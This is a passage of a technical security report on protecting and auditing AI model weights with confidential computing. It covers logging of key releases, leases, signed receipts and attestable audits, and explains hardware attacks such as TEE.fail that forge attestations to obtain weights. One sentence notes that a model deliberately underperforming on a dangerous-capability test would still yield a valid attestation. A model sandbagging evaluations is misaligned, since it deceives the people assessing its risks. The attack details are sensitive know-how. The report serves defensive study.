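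The confidential virtual machine in the example is better protected, as long as the loader never saves the data key to disk. Every start then requires a new attestation and a new key release. If the operator rolls the server back or starts a second copy elsewhere, the KMS log gets a record that the operator cannot delete. The loader can create a new signing key pair at each start and include the public key in its attestation, and the KMS can copy that key into the release record. The developer should then have one set of use records for every release record. If there are two release records but only one set of use records, either a set is missing or one start failed before the server answered any requests.

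### Counters and backup copies

A common defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. The enclave raises the counter whenever it saves data and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, the enclave can recognise old data because their stored value is lower than the counter's. The counter must be stored where it survives restarts and the host cannot reset it.

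Confidential virtual machines have no such counter. Some SGX machines had one, but *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) cites delays of 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and hardware that wears out within days. At two requests a second, the updates alone would take 12 to 50% of the time.

An outside service can keep the counter instead. *CVM-Store*, a storage system for confidential virtual machines, works this way. Each log entry contains its own counter value, the previous entry's value, and a checksum that only someone with the secret key can produce. If the host swaps two entries or removes one, the values no longer match. The system also stores the first and last values separately so it can detect missing entries at either end of the log.

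To save time, *CVM-Store* can update the outside counter once per batch of writes (an "epoch"). In blocking mode, new writes wait until the service confirms the previous batch, so an attacker who crashes the machine can erase at most one batch. Without blocking, the attacker can erase up to two batches.

*Rollbaccine* copies disk writes to a second machine, which can restore the data after an attack. Chu and colleagues distinguish this from systems that only detect a rollback. Those systems keep the software from running on old data, but the software may then be unable to continue, so the attacker still causes an outage.

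Customers can also act as witnesses. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a server that notifies a customer when enough others, typically a majority, have acknowledged a request. The loader in the example could more simply send each customer a signed receipt with the record's number and the latest hash. Two different receipts for the same number would prove that the log had been forked, but customers would have to compare their receipts to find out.

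| Defence | What the researchers measured or cited | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGX hardware counter | Each update | 60–250 ms |
| Outside counter services | Each update | 1–76 ms |
| *CVM-Store*, updating the counter for every operation | Reading and writing 256 GB, with a simulated delay of 5 ms to the counter | 7.3–9.7% overhead |
| *CVM-Store*, updating every 281 ms | The same test, for files and logs | About 2.5% overhead |
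| *Rollbaccine* | A database, a distributed file system and a web server | Up to 19% overhead |
| *Rollbaccine* | A mail server that often waits for the disk | 71% less throughput |
| Customers as witnesses | A small database in SGX | 2–28% less throughput |

Batching saves little in the example and weakens the protection. Chu and colleagues note that Nimble, an earlier system, handled writes in batches of 100, and that an attacker could roll back the writes in an unfinished batch. At two requests a second, 100 use records cover 50 seconds. If each record is 1 kB, the whole month produces only 5.2 GB, so the loader can easily send each record to the developer's log server immediately. The server then works as both backup and counter, because it holds the records and the latest number.

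A developer may have good reason to restore an old state, for example after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes treating the data from an authorised restore as a new state with a higher counter value. The log then records the restore, and the system still rejects an attacker's old copy.

### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

The enclave's traffic goes through the host, so the operator can block use records on their way out. Sommer and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model, as does most work on enclaves. The developer can't prevent these attacks, but it can make sure it detects them.

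If the loader numbers its records, the log server can detect a gap. When records 41, 42 and 44 arrive, number 43 is late or lost, and the server can request it again. But if the host drops every record after 44, it leaves no gap for the server to detect.

The loader can therefore send a heartbeat, a short signed message with the latest record number and hash, every minute even when there are no requests. A 30-day month then includes 43,200 heartbeats. If they stop, the developer knows within a minute or two that something is wrong, though about 120 requests could go unrecorded in each minute without a heartbeat. The host could also hold heartbeats back and deliver them later at one-minute intervals, so each one should include a new random number from the log server.

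To limit the loss, the developer can program the audited loader to stop answering when too many records are unconfirmed. With a limit of 1,000 records, the model can keep working for a little over eight minutes after the log connection fails. A host that blocks records to hide requests must let them through once the limit is reached or lose the service. For the most sensitive models, the limit could be zero, so that the loader sends each answer only after the log server has confirmed its record. This adds one network round trip to an answer that may take several seconds to generate.

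### Logging before or after the release

The KMS can store the release record before or after it sends the key. The order matters if something fails between the two steps.

| Event | Log before release | Release before log |
|---|---|---|
| The KMS crashes between the steps | The log shows a release that did not happen | A key is out and the log shows nothing |
| The log server is down | The KMS withholds the key, and the model server cannot start | The model server starts, and its record waits in a queue that may be lost |
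| An attacker deliberately disables the log | The attacker gets no key | The attacker gets a key without a record |
| Normal operation | The key arrives slightly later | No delay |

Logging each key release before it happens is clearly better for the example. The server needs only one key a month, and a short wait makes no difference to a load that takes at least 25 seconds. A false record of a release is also much less harmful than a missing one. The KMS can write "approved" before sending the key and "sent" afterwards, which helps explain a crash. An auditor who finds "approved" without "sent" should assume that the key was sent.

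If the server restarts while the log is down, it cannot get a key, and 7,200 requests go unanswered every hour until it does. Engineers will be tempted to add an emergency switch that releases keys without a record, but an attacker could use the same switch. Running three log servers and requiring two of them to store the record would make such outages rarer without letting any key be released unrecorded.

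This order protects against crashes and outside attackers, but not against a KMS administrator who can replace the software. If the developer has split the data key between two services, the second can require an inclusion proof for the release record, and a witness's signature on the root, before it sends its part. A single dishonest administrator could then not obtain the key without leaving a record.

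### Public logs of approved software

A release record contains the measurement, a hash, of the software that received the key. Outsiders can do little with the hash unless they can find out which program it belongs to and whether everyone else is getting the same program.

For Private Cloud Compute, Apple adds the measurement of every production release to a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Before a device sends a request, it checks that the server's attested measurement is in the log and encrypts the request only for servers that pass. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect. When it announced the service in 2024, it promised to do this within 90 days of adding a release to the log, or sooner if an update replaced the release.

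This log lets outsiders detect a secret version of the software. If Apple, or someone who had broken into its systems, built a special release to spy on one person, that person's device would not use it unless its measurement was in the log, where anyone could see it. Outsiders who compare roots can also notice if Apple removes a release or shows different logs to different people. But a hash doesn't show whether a release is malicious, and a device may use a bad release for weeks before researchers find the problem.

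The developer in the example could publish the measurement of each approved loader in the public log and have the KMS reject any loader not listed there. An intruder who wanted to approve a malicious loader would then have to publish its measurement too. Since the theft could take only minutes, the KMS should also require an entry to be, say, a day old. The wait gives auditors time to look for a loader that matches no known source code, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

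The log also keeps every old loader with known flaws, so an entry there cannot replace current approval in the key-release policy.

Outsiders also need to know the conditions under which the KMS releases the key, and a log of software images does not include them. Trail of Bits considers an enclave that checks the KMS's policy against a built-in hash before using the KMS, but an administrator could change the policy right after the check. The developer can add a rule that forbids all changes, but the key's owner can still ask AWS's support staff to restore the default policy. Trail of Bits knows of no public, append-only log of such policies. A developer that runs its own KMS could create such a log by adding every policy change to the same Merkle tree as its release records.

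## What a key-release record shows about who used the model

Suppose every log entry is genuine and the KMS logged every key release. On day 1 of the example's run, the KMS recorded sending the data key to a loader with an approved measurement. The developer's security team now wants to know whether a particular employee of a customer used the model on day 19. The release record alone doesn't show this, so the team has to establish four more claims, each with its own evidence.

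### From a released key to a person

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The KMS released the key to approved software | The release record, with the quote and the policy in force that day | The hardware signature is genuine |
| That software decrypted this model's weights | A signed message from the loader with a hash of the weights | The loader does what its audited source code says |
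| The model answered a given request | A use record or receipt with hashes of the prompt and answer | Nobody has taken over the loader |
| The request came from a given account | A login token that the loader checked | Nobody stole the token |
| A given person or program was behind the account | Evidence from outside the server, such as login and device records | Nobody shared the account |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. A chipmaker's signature supports the claim about the key release, while the claim about a person may depend on whether two colleagues share a password. Someone who could forge a quote could make the first three claims falsely appear true, but that would not let them change login and device records kept elsewhere.

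The release record should include a hash of the policy that the KMS applied. *CATP* (2026), a design for recording which actions a system permits AI agents to take, copies such hashes from the entry written at the time of the decision and never recalculates them from the current policy file. Without this precaution, an auditor who reads the log a year later might judge a release by a policy adopted after it.

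A released key does not prove that the loader decrypted anything. The loader may have crashed, or the host may have failed to deliver the file. To confirm decryption, the loader can hash the decrypted weights and send the developer the result in a signed message. The hash also identifies the model directly, so an auditor no longer has to trust that the developer gave each model its own key. The checksums in the encrypted file cannot replace this hash, because anyone who knows the data key can build a different file with the same checksums.

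The loader has to hash the weights only once per start. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the weights at start-up and reuses the result for every answer. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) needed about 27 seconds to hash a 15 GB model in *PAL\*M*, a system for attesting to what a model did. At that speed, 2 TB would take an hour. Splitting the file across 32 processor cores would cut this to about two minutes, and the loader could do most of the hashing while the file was still arriving.

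### Renewing permission every day

The release record would be the same whether the server later answered 5.2 million requests or none. A key lease reduces this uncertainty by letting the loader use the key only for a limited time.

| Length of lease | Records in 30 days | Requests per record |
|---|---|---|
| No lease | 1 | 5,184,000 |
| 24 hours | 30 | 172,800 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 7,200 |
| 1 minute | 43,200 | 120 |

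With a 24-hour lease, the 30 records are the original release and 29 renewals. For each renewal, the loader sends a new quote with a new nonce, and the KMS checks it against the current policy. A successful renewal shows that the approved enclave was still running that day. The KMS can also refuse to renew if the developer no longer approves the software or if the processor has a newly discovered flaw. If the developer withdraws approval just after a renewal, the server can answer up to 172,800 more requests before the lease expires, rather than continuing to the end of the month.

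The loader can also include in each renewal its latest record number and hash, which its heartbeats already contain. The KMS log would then have its own copy of the record count, which might rise from 345,600 to 518,400 between the second and third renewals.

Even with a one-minute lease, each key-release record covers 120 requests and doesn't identify who sent them. The record shows only when the model was available, so use records are needed to show what it did.

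A lease works only if the loader erases the weights when the lease expires, because the KMS can refuse a renewal but cannot erase weights already on the server. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, describe a similar limit for enclaves that forward requests to AI services: an old enclave still running after an update keeps its keys until it stops, even if the operator has taken it out of service.

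The loader has to wipe the decrypted weights from all eight GPUs and from CPU memory, as well as erase the data key. Erasing only the key would achieve nothing, since the loader doesn't need it after decrypting the weights.

Nobody outside the server can observe the erasure, so the developer infers it from the audited and attested code and the missing renewal. An intruder who took over the loader on day 12 could skip the erasure without changing the measurements. A host operator could also freeze the virtual machine shortly before the lease expired. The weights would then stay in GPU memory, behind the hardware's isolation, until the machine resumed and the loader detected that the lease had expired.

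Leases make the model depend on the KMS all month. If the KMS is available 99.9% of the time and the loader makes one attempt at each of the 29 renewals, there is about a 3% chance that at least one will fail. The loader would then have to erase 2 TB of weights and load them again. If the loader instead starts 12 hours before each lease expires and keeps trying, only an outage of more than 12 hours would stop the service.

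Leases also conflict with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's suggestion to keep the KMS offline until an enclave needs it. Renewing a lease daily would take thirty 15-minute connections a month, for a total of 7.5 hours. That is 1% of the month, compared with 0.03% for a single connection. A daily lease still seems reasonable for the example. An hourly lease would limit use after a withdrawal to 7,200 requests, but engineers would have less than an hour to repair a broken KMS.

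### Signed receipts for individual requests

To prove that the model answered a particular request, the enclave can sign a receipt that links the prompt, the model and the answer. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "inference card". Its SGX enclave hashes all three and has the hardware sign the result.

The hardware signature took 23 to 32 milliseconds per answer. Duddu and colleagues also tested a faster method, in which the hardware attests to a signing key once, when the enclave starts, and software then signs each answer with that key. Each software signature took less than 5 milliseconds.

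A GPU server practically has to use the faster method. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to attest to a TDX enclave and one H100. At two requests a second, attesting to each answer separately would create about 1.5 seconds of work every second.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also uses a signing key that the enclave creates at launch. It adds a timestamp from an outside authority, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the server's clock.

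A customer in the example could check a receipt in four steps:

1. Verify the attestation, which contains the loader's measurement and the public half of its signing key.
2. Use that public key to check the signature on the receipt.
3. Compare the hash of the weights with the one the developer published for the model.
4. Hash its own copies of the prompt and answer, and compare the results with the receipt.

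An auditor usually can't confirm a receipt by running the prompt again, because a model's output is partly random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that the signature on such a receipt ties one outcome to one attested system but doesn't show that the model would always give that outcome. The receipt's reliability therefore depends on the audit of the loader that signed it.

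Services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. In the design by Wang and Tian, the enclave signs a closing record after the last piece, so a user whose connection breaks halfway has part of an answer and no record. A user could exploit this by disconnecting just before the end of an answer. The loader in the example should therefore log each request when it starts and again when it finishes.

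### Which account, and who was behind it

The loader can identify the account from a token, a short signed statement from an identity provider such as the customer's login system. The loader has to check the token itself, because if software outside the enclave checked it and passed on only a name, the host operator could substitute a different name. The loader also needs the identity provider's public key from a source the host cannot alter, such as the loader's own measured image.

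Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so a thief's requests would appear under the victim's account. A stronger design ties the token to a private key on the user's device, and the device uses that key to sign a hash of each request. The use record can then include a signature that neither the host operator nor the developer could have made.

Many requests come from programs. A program can have its own credential, called a workload identity, and if it runs in an enclave, it can also attest to the software it is running. The use record then identifies the calling program but not the person who started it.

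AI agents make that person harder to find because one instruction can lead to hundreds of requests. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it, so the agent cannot write the record of its own actions. The receipt identifies the agent by a value derived from its token. This value shows which permission the agent used, but an investigator still has to find out who granted it.

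When people share an account, the use records don't show which of them used the model. Suppose a customer's 400 employees all reach the model through a gateway, a server that forwards their requests under one service account. All 5.2 million use records would contain the same account name. The gateway may keep its own list of who sent each request, but its operator can edit that list.

Wang and Tian explain that a commercial gateway usually decrypts the prompts, chooses the AI provider and model, and logs its own choices. A dishonest operator could substitute a cheaper model and hide the change. They cite a study of 428 such gateways that found malicious code inserted into answers and one transfer out of a wallet the researchers had set up.

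One remedy is to move the part of the gateway that handles prompts into an enclave. The customer specifies in advance which models it accepts and when the gateway may switch between them. For example, it might allow provider B only after provider A has timed out. The closing record lists every attempt, so the customer's software can reject an answer from B if the gateway never tried A.

This added about 0.4 milliseconds to a request in a controlled test. The test with real providers sent only 30 requests through an AWS Nitro enclave. The closing record also shows only which model the gateway requested. In the example, the loader's receipt would show which model ran.

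Connecting the two records takes one more step because a gateway often rewrites a request, which changes its hash. *AEX* (2026), a design for attesting to the answers of AI services, has each trusted intermediary sign a receipt with the hash before and after its change. If a user's request has hash A and two intermediaries turn it into B and then C, an auditor needs both receipts to trace A to the loader's record of C.

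The gateway's simpler option is to pass on each employee's own token, encrypted for the enclave. Gateways that must read or change prompts, perhaps to remove personal data, need the chain of receipts. With either method, the record identifies only an account or a device. To show that a named employee typed the prompt on day 19, the team needs other evidence, such as a fingerprint login or the employee's statement.

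### Attesting to a model's test results

A hash identifies the weights but doesn't show how the model behaves. A regulator may want proof that customers are using the model that passed a safety test.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave and an auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. Neither can read what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that covers hashes of the model, code and questions. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that the weights match the audited hash. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

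Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which cannot use GPUs. They ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to four bits per weight, and compared it with the same model on an ordinary CPU and, at 16 bits, on a GPU:

| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
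| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary CPU. Most of the difference arises because the enclave had no GPU. Confidential GPUs have since shown only small slowdowns, which suggests that cost is no longer a serious objection.

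Compression is a bigger problem because a compressed model may behave differently from the full one. If a model is too large for the audit enclave, the design lets the developer test a compressed version and attest that it came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the compressed version's score as a valid approximation for the full model, but the attestation proves only where the compressed version came from. A regulator should insist on testing the version that customers use.

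The published protocols also leave out protection against replayed messages and a way to change keys, which a real system would need.

Chantasantitam and colleagues brought this kind of attestation to GPUs, using Intel TDX and one H100. Their system can attest to training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), tests and conversations. An auditor can combine these attestations, for instance to show that a model fine-tuned on a certain dataset gave a certain answer.

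A conversation of 50 prompts with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 256 seconds with attestation and 227 without. A single prompt took 43 seconds with attestation and 15 without. Attestation added about 29 seconds in both cases, nearly all of it spent hashing the weights. This delay would hardly matter on a server that hashes its weights once a month.

Training data need a different kind of hash. The data can be too large for the enclave's memory, so they stay on the host's disk, and the software reads the records in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues turn each record into a number, multiply the numbers, and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the remainder is 6 in any order. Each record's number also depends on its position in the dataset, so the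 host cannot swap two records unnoticed.

With the data on disk, this slowed fine-tuning by 1.4 to 2.3%. Simple dataset processing, which needs much less computation per record, took about 60 to 75% longer.

The researchers exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. They also assume the model fits in one GPU's memory. Their formal proof treats the enclave and GPU as a single unit, so it does not cover a host that swaps the GPU.

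Some related tools are also immature. AICert, a tool for tracing how a model was trained, was still under development in August 2025, so RAND warned against using it in production.

Attestation also cannot fix a flawed test. Duddu and colleagues point out that it guarantees which calculation ran, but not that the calculation was correct. If a model deliberately performed badly on a test of dangerous skills, the attestation of its low score would still be valid.

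### Showing that nobody else used the model

A valid use record shows that a request happened, but a missing record is much weaker evidence that none did. Suppose someone publishes a fraudulent letter and the developer suspects that its model wrote it. The security team hashes the letter and finds no match among the use records. The model may still have written it, because someone could have changed a comma afterward, which would change the hash, or used a stolen copy of the model without creating a record.

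| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| This enclave answered no other requests | The loader records every request, and the record numbers have no gaps |
| No other enclave received the key | The KMS log is complete, and nobody has another copy of the data key or wrapping key |
| Nobody used the model anywhere else | Every copy of the weights and keys stays within systems that log each use |

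Receipts cannot fill this gap. *CATP* states that its signature covers only the selected entry and provides no evidence about later entries or undisclosed logs. Ten valid receipts show that a customer sent at least ten requests, but the customer may have sent thousands.

Even a complete KMS log cannot rule out use of the model elsewhere. Someone with an unencrypted backup, or with the encrypted file and a copy of the 32-byte data key, could run the model for years without contacting the KMS.

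To rule this out, the developer would have to account for the weights from the moment they existed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches. The developer can harden its training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has encrypted them, or it can train the model inside an enclave and encrypt the weights before they leave.

Destroying a file does not prove that nobody copied it first. Training the model in an enclave provides much better evidence, but a model with a trillion parameters would need many servers, and confidential computing across several servers is still difficult. Schnabl and colleagues do something similar on a small scale when their enclave compresses a model and encrypts the result before returning it.

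If the developer in the example trained its model on ordinary servers, it can honestly say that the approved enclave answered only the recorded requests, but not that nobody else used the model.

### Recording use without exposing prompts

A log of every prompt would help the developer investigate misuse, but it would also give insiders and thieves a new way to read users' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want users to be able to check that a service does not save or log their data in a form that someone could read later.

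Encryption hides prompts from the host operator, but the operator can still see the timing and size of requests, as in Cohere's service. A use record containing only these details therefore gives the operator little new information. Adding the account name reveals more, so the loader should encrypt its records for the developer's log server.

Recording hashes of the prompts is an imperfect compromise because someone can check a guessed prompt against its hash, as with entries in a Merkle tree. Wang and Tian acknowledge this weakness in their own design, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* overlooks it and claims that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the original text.

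Suppose a company often sends the prompt "Summarise the sick leave of employee" followed by a four-digit number. Anyone who has the log and knows the wording can hash all 10,000 versions in well under a second.

Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as it does for other log entries. If the loader sends the value only to the user, the user can later reveal it with the prompt to prove what the prompt was. However, the developer then cannot search the log for a known prompt.

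| What the use record contains | What the developer can investigate | Who could learn the prompt from it |
|---|---|---|
| Account, time and length only | The amount and pattern of use | Nobody, in most cases |
| A plain hash as well | Whether anyone sent a known text | Anyone with the log who can guess the text |
| A hash with a random value that the user keeps | Prompts that users choose to reveal | Nobody without the user's help |
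| The prompt, encrypted for an outside party | Prompts that the outside party agrees to decrypt | The outside party, or a thief with its key |

*Notarized Agents* encrypts each receipt for the person or organisation that owns the agent, so a public log can store the receipt without exposing its contents. The receipts contain only hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs.

The loader can protect account names in a similar way by writing a pseudonym in each record, while the customer keeps the list that connects pseudonyms to employees. If the developer saw 40,000 requests under one pseudonym on day 19, it could ask the customer who sent them.

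For the example, a pseudonym and a hash with a random value seem the best default. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon may reasonably decide it also needs the encrypted prompts. Users should know this before they send anything, and they can check it if the developer publishes the loader's source code.

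## Attacks on the hardware and forged attestations

The KMS in the example releases the data key because the loader's attestation carries a signature from Intel's hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the key used to make such signatures. An attacker with that key can produce a valid attestation for an enclave that does not exist.

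### How TEE.fail works

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a small device between a server's motherboard and a DDR5 memory module, the type used in current machines, and recorded the traffic between them. The setup cost less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss such attacks as feasible only for well-funded laboratories.

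The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The host operator in the example already has that and access to the room.

The device recorded only ciphertext, but AES-XTS always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. The repetitions recorded while the processor signed a single quote revealed a secret key.

That key belongs to the processor, and Intel has issued a certificate for it. Normally, a small Intel enclave holds the key and uses it to certify the quoting enclave, which signs the quotes. With the processor's key, Chuang and colleagues could certify a quoting key they had created in ordinary software and use it to sign any quote on any computer.

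The attacked server had all of Intel's updates, and verifiers gave it Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate". According to Ritual's essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at that rating. A KMS that compared the measurements with its reference values would have rejected that quote, but a forger can just as easily copy the approved measurements.

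The Ritual essay puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack. Either would fit into a routine maintenance visit. Someone has to remove a memory module to install the device, so an operator would have to shut the server down to do this during the 30-day run, but could do it before day 1 without interrupting the run.

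### Borrowed GPU reports

GPU attestation did not prevent the attack. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer and presented it alongside their forged CPU quote. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed Nvidia's check while running with no enclave protection. Both used dstack, Phala Network's tool for running containers under TDX.

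The GPU's signature in this attack was real, so nobody had to steal a key from a GPU. The attackers forged the CPU's evidence, which was the only evidence that could show that the GPU was attached to the enclave. CENSUS's method of linking the two would also fail, because a forger can put any certificate hash in the quote.

A KMS that checks GPU evidence therefore makes the attacker find a genuine GPU in confidential mode somewhere, which is little more than an inconvenience. In the example, the KMS leaves the GPU check to the loader, so nobody checks the GPUs if the loader is fictitious.

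### A valid record of a loader that never ran

Suppose the host operator steals the key of the example server's own processor before day 1 and then uses a forged quote to request the data key.

| What the KMS checks | What has really happened |
|---|---|
| Intel certified the key behind the signature | The operator's software signed the quote with stolen credentials |
| The measurement matches the approved loader | The operator copied the measurement |
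| The nonce is correct | The operator put the new nonce in the quote |
| The quote covers the loader's public key | The operator created the key pair and has the private key |
| Debugging is off and the patches are current | The operator filled in these values |

All the checks succeed, so the KMS encrypts the data key for the operator and writes a release record. The operator decrypts the data key, then the 2 TB of weights.

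The log's protections don't help, because nobody has tampered with the log. The KMS wrote the record, the inclusion proof is correct, and an honest witness would sign the root. An auditor who checked all of this would conclude that an approved loader received the key on day 1, though no such loader ever ran.

The operator could also serve the model to the developer's customers as agreed. It can use the forged quote to certify a signing key it holds, then sign use records and heartbeats and send them on time. At the end of the month, there would be one release record and one matching set of use records. But the operator could also have run the model for itself as often as it liked without recording that use. A daily lease would not stop this, because the operator could forge a new quote for each renewal and ignore the order to erase the weights.

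Dividing the data key between two services doesn't help either if both rely on Intel's signature, because the forged quote would satisfy both.

The developer is more likely to detect the theft if it happens while the genuine loader is running, because a second release record would then appear in a month that should have only one. The security team should therefore investigate every extra release, even if the host operator explains it as a restart after a power failure.

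An attacker can also steal keys from an enclave without forging an attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked a node of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data confidential in SGX, and extracted a private key from the application's enclave. This gave them the master key for the whole network without needing Intel's signing key. The loader in the example has a similar weak point, the temporary private key that decrypts the KMS's reply. If an operator extracted that key, the operator would also have the data key, and the release record would still be accurate because the approved loader did receive it.

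### How far one stolen key reaches

One processor's key cannot decrypt the memory of other servers or sign attestations as those servers. But a verifier that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor will also accept attestations forged with the key of any such processor. One compromised key therefore endangers every service with this policy, however well the service guards its own machines.

The thief could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and send the KMS a forged quote from there, without ever going near the example server. The thief would also need a network route to the KMS, and the encrypted weights and wrapped data key from cloud storage.

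Intel can revoke a processor's certificate once it learns that someone has stolen the key. It may never learn, because a forged quote looks the same as a real one. If the theft is discovered, the developer has to doubt every release record that carries that processor's identifier and is dated after the last time it can show the key was safe. The theft doesn't make records from other processors less reliable.

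Adding more sites increases the risk of theft. The Ritual essay points out that running the same calculation with several operators makes cheating easier to detect, because one honest operator can report a different result. Secrets, however, become less safe with more operators, because each one that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. If a developer serves one model from ten data centres, a thief has ten places to steal the same 2 TB of weights from.

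### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, came out shortly before TEE.fail. One of them, WireTap, came from the same two universities as TEE.fail and also recorded encrypted traffic. Its developers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network, which then sent them the secret from which the network derives its keys.

Battering RAM uses a device that can interfere with memory as well as observe it. The device behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then redirects some addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. Intel accepted this replay weakness when it dropped the counter tree from SGX. KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says the device costs less than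 50 euros. Intel and AMD's earlier fixes for BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024, check for tampering at start-up, before the device becomes active.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | The motherboard | The motherboard, for under 45 minutes | The motherboard and control of the operating system |
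| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Result | Reads, changes or replays protected memory | Steals a signing key and forges SGX quotes | Steals a processor's key and forges SGX and TDX quotes; on AMD, steals keys from software in the enclave |

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that WireTap and Battering RAM do not require a software bug. Money is not an obstacle for anyone who wants a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so the main difficulty is getting physical access to the server.

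### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks need no physical access, so physical security doesn't prevent them. The host operator's administrators could carry them out, as could an intruder with one of their accounts. Most of the recent ones affect AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | What a hostile host could do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | Return part of an enclave's state to an earlier value | AMD issued updates |
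| Microcode flaw, CVE-2024-56161 (2025) | Change how an AMD processor carries out its instructions | AMD issued updates, and attestation shows whether they are active |
| BadAML (2025) | Run code in the enclave's kernel through hardware tables | Measure the tables, or restrict what the kernel can reach |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Tamper with the table of page owners while the machine sets it up | AMD issued firmware updates |
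| Fabricked (2026) | Misdirect memory traffic from start-up onwards | AMD issued firmware updates |
| StackWarp (2026) | Divert a program inside the enclave or corrupt its data | AMD issued updates |
| Ciphertext side channels | Infer secrets from ciphertext that repeats | Newer AMD processors hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor |
| *TDXploit* | Run a TDX enclave one instruction at a time and observe it | The attack defeated a fix that Intel had already shipped |

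The first six attacks let the host interfere with what the enclave does, often by exploiting an error in AMD's firmware or microcode (the low-level code that controls a processor's instructions). The last two are side channels, which only leak information.

CacheWarp was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The attack can undo a recent change. A program that loses the result of a password check this way, for example, may continue as if the check had succeeded.

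Ciphertext side channels exploit the same repetition in ciphertext as TEE.fail, but a hostile hypervisor can read the ciphertext without attaching any device. The blog's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used such a channel to extract model weights. The leak comes from values that change as the processor computes with the weights, so it mainly affects models that run on the CPU, rather than on GPUs like the one in the example.

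AMD's latest server processors, based on its Zen 5 design, hide an enclave's ciphertext from the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues instead read the ciphertext from the memory bus, and recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked on code that OpenSSL's developers had written to leak nothing through its timing.

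Researchers showed that a host could pause an Intel TDX enclave after each instruction, which makes many side channels far more precise. Intel strengthened its defence in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, which stopped all known methods of doing this. *TDXploit* reported a flaw in that defence that again let a host step through an enclave, with a success rate above 99.99%.

A patch protects the weights only if the host installs it and the KMS requires it. AMD gives each security update a higher version number, which appears in the attestation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which seems to describe the flaw behind Fabricked, gives the minimum version number a verifier should require for each processor family. The server updates came out between 26 November and 15 December 2025. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, which appears to cover RMPocalypse, lists three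 generations of AMD's EPYC server processors as affected. AMD says an enclave can confirm the fix for the microcode flaw through its own attestation report.

A developer using AMD servers should therefore raise the minimum version in its key-release policy after each of these announcements, so that machines without the update are refused keys. Older release records remain a problem, because a machine that attested correctly in October 2025 may have had a flaw known only to AMD and a research group, and the signature on its attestation will still verify years later.

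### A root secret on AMD's Milan processors

Version numbers are reliable only if a machine with old firmware cannot pretend to have new firmware. AMD tries to guarantee this with a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret called the root seed, and the firmware receives a value that the chip calculates by hashing the seed many times. Newer firmware gets a value with fewer hashes. In simplified form, with version numbers from 0 to 255:

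value for version 200 = the seed hashed 55 times

value for version 201 = the seed hashed 54 times

An attacker who breaks into firmware version 201 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 200, but can't get the value for version 202 because reversing a hash is infeasible. The firmware derives its signing key from this value, so an attacker who runs old, flawed firmware can sign only as old firmware, and a verifier can reject those signatures.

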